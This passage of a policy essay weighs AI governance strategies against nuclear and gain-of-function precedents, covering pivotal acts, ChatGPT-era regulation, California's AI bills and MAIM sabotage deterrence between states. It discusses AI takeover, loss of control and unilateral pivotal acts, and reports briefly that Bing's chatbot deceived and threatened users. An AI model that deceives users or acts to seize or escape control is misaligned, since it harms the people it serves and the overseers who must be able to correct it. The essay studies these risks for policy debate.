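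It is also doubtful that the attack would have worked. One military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs for use against 17 Soviet cities. The United States had about seven at the end of that year and 13 at the end of 1947. Secrecy was so strict that the planners didn't know how few there were. The Soviet atomic sites were far apart, and American intelligence knew little about where they were. Anyone planning a pivotal act, or the more limited sabotage of a rival's AI project, would have the same difficulty finding every target.

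A monopoly on powerful AI might be more tempting to use than the monopoly on the atomic bomb was. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to its owner's power. The leader might therefore be able to do much more with its lead, and its rivals would have more reason to fear that lead.

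### The Soviet test

Both strategies depended on how long the monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, usually predicted twenty years. He thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and that the United States and its allies could buy up most of the world's supply. His reasoning was hard to check because he kept the buying programme secret. People trusted his forecasts because they assumed he knew things they didn't.

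Scientists with less authority made better forecasts. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime research, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Franck and colleagues had expected the American lead to last three or four years. They thought it very unlikely that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, would have no large uranium deposits. Cost did not rule out a Soviet bomb either. Carl Shulman later estimated that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the American bomb project.

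Groves's forecast weakened the case for both strategies, because officials who expected a long monopoly saw little need to bargain it away or start a war to protect it. An AI developer deciding whether it has time to consult governments will similarly have to forecast how soon rivals could catch up. The people with the most secret information may again be the most confident in their forecasts but not the most accurate.

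The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Many policymakers had been so sure of the American lead that they had opposed developing a system to detect a Soviet test.

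## Gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

John Wentworth's main evidence against Critch came from gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other microbe in ways that make it deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new species. They hope to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines in advance. The danger is that an altered virus could escape from the laboratory and start a pandemic.

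When Critch's post appeared in April 2022, Wentworth replied that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and had already seen frightening demonstrations of it, yet had not banned it. He asked how a demonstration of AI would get governments in such a world to act together. Yudkowsky similarly challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, because that should be vastly simpler than Idea A, in which humanity prepares emergency means of destroying AI hardware.

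Wentworth admitted that the analogy wasn't great, because dangerous AI should be harder to ban than gain-of-function research. People know what a plague looks like, whereas he thought the central problems with AI were the ones that are hard to notice. There is also no huge economic incentive to make viruses more dangerous. If he is right about these differences, they strengthen his argument, since a world that can't ban gain-of-function research is unlikely to ban dangerous AI.

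### The influenza papers and the first pauses

In late 2011, the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Natural H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had funded both teams.

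This was close to the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind, because it showed influential people that something alarming was possible. But some of the most influential people had funded the work. On 30 December 2011, before either paper was out, NIH director Francis Collins, its head of infectious disease research Anthony Fauci, and a third senior NIH official defended the experiments in a *Washington Post* article called "A flu risk worth taking".

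*The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) argues that this article silenced other virologists, and that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits before the work began. Wain-Hobson is a virologist who campaigns against gain-of-function research, and his claim that the article silenced others is hard to check. But the officials were defending research that their own agency had funded, so they were not neutral.

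A government advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared by the middle of the year.

Thirty-nine influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, responded to the outcry in January 2012 by promising to stop this kind of work on H5N1 for 60 days. The promise bound only the people who made it. They extended it, then ended it themselves in January 2013, saying that most of its aims had been met. The US government also issued policies in 2012 and 2014 that required its agencies, and later universities, to screen government-funded research on a list of dangerous microbes and toxins.

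Accidents led to the next pause. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, and a storeroom on NIH's campus turned out to contain old vials of smallpox virus. In October, the White House stopped new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers who already had federal money for such work to stop voluntarily, while those with other funding could continue.

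That pause lasted until December 2017. After a long official review, the government replaced it with a rule that a panel at the health department had to examine each risky proposal before the department funded it. The rule applied only to researchers seeking the department's money. It was still in place in 2022, when Wentworth said that the world had not banned the research.

### COVID-19 and the order of May 2025

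The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that scientists kept the debate among themselves until COVID-19. The debate then became a political fight because people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, a claim that remains disputed. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, the Republican senator Rand Paul accused Fauci of funding gain-of-function research in China (Evans and Muldoon, 2021).

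The Biden administration reviewed the old rules after the pandemic and issued a broader policy in May 2024. It applied to researchers and institutions with federal funding and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

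According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order also directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign institutions in "countries of concern", such as China, or in countries with inadequate oversight. Inside the United States, it suspended federally funded projects that might be dangerous. NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the two instructions, from May and June 2025, with which the agency began terminating or suspending such work.

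The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful or contagious, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an agency can fund it after a new independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban.

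In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and says it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But the American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officers said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

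The policy has a large gap. According to one of its footnotes, stopping all such research by American institutions would require a new law. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The main penalty is the loss of federal funding for up to five years.

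Enforcement begins with researchers declaring whether their own proposals are dangerous. Funding agencies check these declarations, and each year the board may randomly audit up to a quarter of those that report no danger. A false report of no danger that got past the agency would therefore have at least a 75% chance of escaping the board's audit that year.

Much of this system doesn't exist yet. The policy gives agencies until about 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension from May 2025 continues until the new system is running. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says that potentially dangerous projects remain paused until the agency has set its own requirements. NIH is also taking comments on wider laboratory safety rules until 19 October,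 according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

### How far the history supports Wentworth

Wentworth's literal claim is still true in October 2026. The strictest rule described above only withholds one government's funding for the research, so it doesn't stop an American company that uses its own money or a foreign laboratory with no American funding.

Demonstrations did have an effect. The researchers announced their moratorium within months of the outcry over the influenza work, and the 2014 pause followed that summer's accidents almost as quickly. The resulting rules, however, covered too few people and didn't last.

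The two earlier pauses lasted about 12 and 38 months, and the current suspension has lasted 17 so far. Together they make up about five and a half of the almost fifteen years since January 2012. That total overstates how much research was restricted, because the pauses covered different work and none of them covered everyone. Gain-of-function research is therefore a bad precedent for Critch's proposal, which needs a lasting rule that covers every builder.

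About fourteen and a half years passed between the news of the influenza experiments and a standing federal policy against funding similar ones. If AI systems go from alarming to uncontrollable in a few years, a response this slow would come too late.

It is also hard to credit the eventual ban to the original demonstration, because a pandemic came in between and a president from the party most hostile to Fauci signed the order. An AI developer that wants regulation can arrange a demonstration for senators, but it can't plan on a disaster that kills millions of people and turns one party against the technology.

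One commenter thought it was odd for Wentworth to demand an exact mechanism. After Hiroshima, it would have been hard to say exactly how governments would avoid destroying each other with nuclear weapons, yet so far they have avoided it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a detailed forecast as proof of failure. But Wentworth had also offered bird flu research as a case in which the hoped-for result had not arrived, and the nuclear example gives no reason to expect AI to turn out more like nuclear weapons than like bird flu.

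### Whether AI would be harder to ban

Everybody agrees that a pandemic would be terrible, but experts disagreed for years about whether the research made one more likely, so Wentworth's claim that the danger from pathogens is clearer is only partly right. In a 2012 article that Wain-Hobson criticises, Fauci wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks. He thought a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature, and that researchers needed to stay ahead of it. Supporters of the research could therefore tell a legislator frightened by the experiments that stopping them was more dangerous than continuing.

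AI developers can make the same kind of argument, for example that people need powerful AI to defend against other people's powerful AI. The dispute over viruses was therefore a harder test of regulation than Wentworth's description suggests, which makes the failure to ban the research slightly weaker evidence against regulation.

Another commenter suggested that governments had been slow because the experts they relied on were judging the safety of their own work, with their careers and reputations at stake. If so, Critch was right to insist on outsiders with no stake, but the case also shows how hard they can be to find, since the people who understand a new technology best are often those who build it or fund it.

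The difference in funding is more important. The government pays for so much virus research that it can stop a lot of the work by withholding grants, without a new law from Congress. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so an order like the one of May 2025 would barely slow the leading companies. To stop them, a government would need a law that covers private work, which still doesn't exist for gain-of-function research. The companies would also have far more money than virologists do to lobby against such a law.

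Profit does make regulation easier in one way. Drug companies survive heavy regulation because their products earn enough to pay for it. Scientists who alter viruses have no such income, so large fines and constant inspections would effectively ban their work. AI companies could probably afford strict safety rules, so they might fight them less fiercely. This helps somewhat if the goal is to have AI built more carefully, but not if the goal is to make the companies stop.

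In a reply to Wentworth, the commenter who expected states to see AI as a threat to themselves thought that dangerous viruses mainly threatened individuals. Another commenter answered that COVID-19 had severely strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease could do much worse.

The answer seems stronger than the reply. Governments had just been through a disaster that threatened their control of events, and the two most powerful, the United States and China, did not respond with a joint ban on risky virus research. The American order even treats China mainly as a place where the United States must not fund the research. An AI system might take over from a government and keep control, whereas a virus can only weaken one. But nothing in the virus case suggests that fear of a takeover would be enough to make states cooperate.

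### A ban as practice

Some people took Wentworth's example as a suggestion. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a reply to his comment, considers campaigning against gain-of-function research to learn how to ban dangerous AI. Campaigners might discover what works, or at least run into the obstacles while the stakes were lower. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI directly could do lasting harm by making the industry hostile, or by making one party known as anti-AI and pushing the other to defend AI. The writer recalled, without much confidence, that leading biosecurity experts had not prioritized a gain-of-function ban because they saw easier ways to reduce the risk.

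The 2025 order only weakly supports this idea. It shows that a determined president can stop federal funding quickly, but he acted after a pandemic and years of partisan conflict, which is a poor model for a campaign meant to avoid partisanship. The order also doesn't solve the campaigners' hardest problems, private work and foreign governments.

The same reply distinguishes two claims that Wentworth's example can blur. The first is that regulation may be very hard. The second, which Critch made, is that preparing a pivotal act may still frighten rivals and destroy trust. The failure to ban virus research is evidence for the first claim but has no bearing on the second. Someone could accept both and think that regulation is unlikely to work but is still the best option available.

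### Wentworth's partial concession

In a later comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, written no later than May 2024, Wentworth looked back on a year in which ChatGPT and its successors had drawn governments' attention to AI. He gave up some credit for his pessimism about governments, but didn't think he necessarily had to give up much, because there was still no ban on work to make AI more capable.

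The concession is small, but it weakens the analogy in a way that Wentworth's original caveats did not. He had expected AI to be the harder case, but governments began to act on it while the rules on gain-of-function research still did not cover private work. One possible reason is that millions of people could try a chatbot, whereas hardly anyone outside virology had seen a gain-of-function experiment. Public familiarity may matter more than Wentworth allowed, at least for getting legislatures to take up a subject.

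He made the concession before the order of May 2025 introduced the American funding ban. The ban is a reason for him to concede a little more, since a government did eventually act against the research he had used as his example of inaction. But it is no reason to expect governments to act jointly, which is what he originally asked Critch to explain.

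## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the laws that followed, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a considerably more capable model, in March 2023. Within months, governments were holding hearings on AI and drafting rules, which prompted Wentworth's concession. The two releases were the first large test of Critch's idea that surprising capabilities would persuade outsiders to support regulation.

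It was an imperfect test, because ChatGPT was built as a product, not as a warning. Most of what people saw it do was useful or funny, and none of it looked like a threat to human survival.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. If both groups were random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points. Hatz and her co-authors can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT, but several obvious ones, such as new image generators and rival chatbots, were also releases that anyone could try.

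Laws came more slowly. Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but passed no comprehensive AI law. State legislators introduced 191 and enacted 14, many of them on narrow subjects such as faked videos in political advertising.

### Altman's demonstrations to Congress

In 2021, OpenAI sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to demonstrate the image generator DALL-E to lawmakers, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). The demonstration had no visible effect on legislation. ChatGPT reached far more people, partly because Microsoft built it into widely used products, as *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

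In January 2023, Altman showed GPT-4 to members of Congress at a private breakfast, about two months before the public could use it. By June, he had discussed AI with at least 100 members. At a dinner for 60 of them in May, he had ChatGPT write a bill naming a post office after one host, Ted Lieu, and a speech for the other, Mike Johnson, to introduce it. Johnson said the live demonstrations had amazed many members, according to Newsio (2023). The post office bill showed that the system was clever, but it gave nobody a reason to restrict it. Johnson became Speaker of the House five months after the dinner, with more control than anyone over which bills it voted on, but the House still passed no general law on AI.

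The next morning, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing with a more worrying demonstration, a fake recording of his own voice. Altman testified that government regulation would be "critical" for reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models, CNN (2023) reported. He also proposed a new agency to license AI systems. At a later hearing, Blumenthal recalled the cloned voice and said that the future was "here and now", according to his office. He hoped to present legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not enact his plan.

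Some critics objected to developers giving the demonstrations. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, pointed out that Altman was a stakeholder as well as an expert, and that licensing could favour established companies like his. The linguist Emily Bender complained, in a report carried by KTVZ, that a company facing regulation had put on a "magic show" for its regulators. Critch had asked for a neutral audience and said less about who should present. The presenter matters too, because a developer can choose to show what impresses people and leave out what would alarm them.

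### Commitments, an executive order and a summit

The White House moved faster than Congress. In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. In July, seven companies made voluntary promises to test their systems before release, partly with outside testers, and to share information about risks.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out. The funding ban on gain-of-function research had taken far longer. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make leading developers share their safety test results with the government. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety standards. Biden had told his staff that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

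Two days later, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, which is the kind of failure Carl Shulman had warned Yudkowsky about.

The more useful result was the government testing institutes that Britain and the United States announced around the time of the summit. In 2024, both tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. These institutes are close to Critch's neutral outsider, and they can run their own tests instead of watching a demonstration the developer has prepared. But the companies gave access voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release.

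The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive law of the period, began as an ordinary legislative proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, partly because of ChatGPT's success.

### What officials saw and what experts told them

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, demonstrated ChatGPT to him about six months before he signed the order. They asked it about an obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case to a first grader and write a legal brief and a song. She recalled in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) that Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use it, what other countries were doing and what the risks were.

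Biden also saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software that could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Having seen how images and voices could be faked, Biden made labelling AI-generated content a priority, and he worried about telephone scams against older people. The closest he came to seeing an AI escape human control was in a *Mission: Impossible* film he watched at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about.

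Officials heard about the larger dangers mainly from experts. In March 2023, thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Biden's council of science advisers discussed AI at two meetings. The order's requirement to share safety tests fits these warnings better than anything Biden reportedly saw on a screen. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied newspaper opinion articles in Sweden and found, in preliminary results, that academics were steering the public debate there while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

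Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients for a dangerous pathogen, and a chatbot had supplied the instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) dates the briefing to 2023 and credits the idea to the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

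The box made the danger vivid, but the officials couldn't tell by looking at it whether the instructions were right or how much the chatbot had added to what an expert already knew, so they had to trust Casagrande. He told a Senate forum that his firm had been working with AI developers since February 2023 to test their models and reduce the risk of misuse (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*). This work gave him rare knowledge of the systems, but it also made him less of an outsider.

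Seeing a system helped officials most with harms that a layman can recognise, like a forged voice. They still depended on other people's judgement about the dangers that concern Critch and Yudkowsky.

### How ChatGPT sped up the race

Critch's commenters had feared that demonstrations would create more pressure to build AI than to regulate it, and the response to ChatGPT is good evidence for their view. Google's managers treated ChatGPT as an emergency. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and Microsoft launched one in its Bing search engine the next day. In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. By June, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, most of it under a deal announced in January, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Elon Musk founded another competitor, xAI, the same year.

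Some of this would have happened anyway. Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019, and Google already had a capable chatbot that it had not released. Rivals probably learned more from ChatGPT about how many people wanted a chatbot than about how to build one, but that was enough to change how much they spent.

Faster progress also leaves governments less time. Suppose AI systems would take four years to go from alarming to uncontrollable, and governments need three years to agree on a rule and enforce it. The rule would take effect a year before the systems became uncontrollable. If the demonstration attracts enough money to make progress one and a half times as fast, the four years shrink to two years and eight months, and the rule takes effect four months too late.

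Altman's private preview of GPT-4 was the kind of selective demonstration that Karnofsky recommended, and it probably didn't speed up anyone's research much. But the private demonstrations in 2021 and January 2023 don't seem to have influenced Congress much. Politicians paid attention once millions of their constituents were using the technology, and investors were watching its spread too.

### The veto of SB 1047

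With Congress deadlocked, the main fight over AI legislation moved to California. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

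Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules on such risks. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. OpenAI's position was hard to reconcile with Altman's request for regulation the year before, but he had asked Congress for a federal agency, so the company could say it wanted a different law.

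Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that it judged models by their size. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for anything risky, and so applied strict standards to basic functions. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous month.

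Of his first two objections, one implies that the bill covered too little and the other that it covered too much, as Wiener noted in a statement published by the California State Senate. Wiener added that voluntary promises are unenforceable, and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the bill mainly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

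The phrase "specific, known risks" points to a difficulty for Critch's proposal, since policymakers may be less willing to act on harms that have not happened yet. Newsom signed bills about forged voices and videos, which legislators had already seen, but he vetoed the bill meant to prevent a frontier model from causing a catastrophe, which nobody had seen.

### Whether rules should wait for evidence

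In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use Newsom's veto as an example of a wider mistake. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a government that demands strong evidence before making any rule will often never get it, because the companies that have it are not required to share it.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, sometimes deceived and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents may later help someone sue them. Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory disclosure, because a company can choose to reveal only what makes it look good.

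A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and his co-authors think the successes made engineers readier to neglect warnings. Nine successes say surprisingly little. If each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of nine safe launches in a row would still be

$$0.72^9 \approx 0.05.$$

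Their solution depends on separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, report accidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it makes reporting rules more urgent because they produce the evidence. This also answers part of Newsom's objection to size thresholds. Size is a crude guide to danger, but if exceeding the threshold only triggers process rules, the developer of a harmless large model faces just some extra paperwork.

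They list 15 rules of this kind. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, which was to have a testing institute. Britain and the United States had reacted most visibly to ChatGPT, but they were far behind the European Union, which had started drafting its law before ChatGPT existed.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which would still allow reporting rules. Casper and colleagues find its proposals too vague and object that five of the seventeen had ties to AI businesses that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully but don't show that it is wrong.

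More importantly for this debate, a government can learn through process rules that a developer is about to do something dangerous, but someone must still be willing and able to stop it. If the first clear evidence that a system is uncontrollable appears only once the system exists, even excellent reporting comes too late.

### What survived

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the main support for a rule the Commerce Department had proposed, which would have required companies to report on their large models and computing power. Nothing since 2023 had made AI look less dangerous, but a new president could cancel his predecessor's order with a signature.

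Altman's message had changed too. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he stressed that regulation should not slow American AI companies down, according to Fortune (2025). He had mentioned safety dozens of times in his 2023 testimony, but the subject was absent from this one.

The British and American testing institutes survived, but both dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

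After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had co-written the article that Casper and his co-authors criticised. The group recommended more transparency, and on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. This is almost entirely process regulation, which produces evidence about risks, so in practice the demand for evidence delayed the rules that would supply it by a year. The law also kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, despite Newsom's earlier objection to judging models by their size.

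SB 53 is much weaker than a rule that could stop a dangerous project. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies under its strictest duties, those with revenues above $500 million a year.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Also in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

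## Threats of sabotage between states

California can fine an American company but can't stop a project in China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that powerful states could restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

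*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none tries to gain sole control.

Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans keep control of their system, they might use it to design weapons that overwhelm China, perhaps including its nuclear forces. If they lose control, the system threatens everyone. China's leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

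The sabotage would follow an "escalation ladder", starting with covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The state under attack could back down at any step.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney points out that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will behave this way by default, and they recommend that governments make the standoff safer, for example by agreeing on inspections and building data centres away from cities.

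### What it means for the two strategies

If the prediction is right, rivals would attack a developer before it could carry out a pivotal act. Good motives would hardly protect the developer, because a foreign intelligence service couldn't tell a company that only wanted to melt AI chips from one that would help its government rule the world. A system able to melt the chips could probably also help a government rule the world.

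In the rough calculation comparing the two strategies, a developer acting alone had a 50% chance that nobody would stop it in time and a 0.9% chance of success overall. If foreign sabotage stopped half of the projects that got past every other obstacle, the overall chance would fall to 0.45%.

The threat could also make such a developer more reckless. In a joint essay criticising MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, argue that a side which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike can then prevent the strike. Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A developer that believed it would hurry and hide its work, leaving less time for alignment.

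For people who prefer regulation, MAIM offers a way to enforce a rule between states that don't trust each other. Unlike the Baruch Plan, it doesn't require any state to hand over anything first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that wary states would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect cheating and stop it. They see threats as a first step toward agreements that each side can verify.

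MAIM also depends less on officials being neutral than Critch's proposal does. A defence minister who sees a powerful AI system and wants one for his own army is no longer a neutral outsider, but he still has a strong reason to stop a rival from getting one first.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. MAD threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They argue, for example, that the fear of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could identify the saboteur. They also expect MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement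 that is easier to verify. Mazarr thinks the reliance on striking first is a serious flaw, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so. His point is hard to answer, because a nuclear power that could always retaliate could wait for better information, but a state that waits too long under MAIM may lose its chance to respond.

### Detecting a project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't deter AI projects they can't see. Chips, computing power and data centres are the obvious things to watch, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones, and senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that at least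 a dozen American laboratories are building frontier models, and that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

A state could miss a real bid for dominance, or it could mistake a harmless project for one and attack. For instance, it might misinterpret China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 20 projects, of which one is a real bid and 19 are harmless. If it recognises a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless project 5% of the time, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones. More than half of its alarms would be false, even though it usually judges each project correctly.

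Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They also think spies already have good access, because security at most laboratories is lax. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a government that has publicly promised to act on an alarm will find it harder to wait and check whether the alarm is real.

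### Agreeing where the line lies

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. It is also when people would be most likely to lose control of AI.

David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes too late, though he speaks for himself and not for the whole institute. Once AI systems can do all the research, their owner may be very close to a decisive advantage, and rivals would have little time to notice and respond. States can also approach the line gradually. A model built to write ordinary software will be better at AI research too, so a state can get most of the way there without doing anything that clearly justifies an attack.

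Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test them. A state could also learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

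Ambiguous threats probably work better against cyberattacks than they would against AI development. Both sides would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI each month may never produce an event that both would notice.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of the benefits of AI and turn MAIM into something close to a ban. Yudkowsky had already suggested a ban in 2023, when he wrote that countries in a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue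 data centre.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would halt a rival's AI development. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved copy. Attacks that damage hardware have trouble reaching all of it, as Stuxnet did in Iran, and AI computers belong to many organisations in many places. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but never halted either, though he admits that the sample is limited. Mazarr goes further, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

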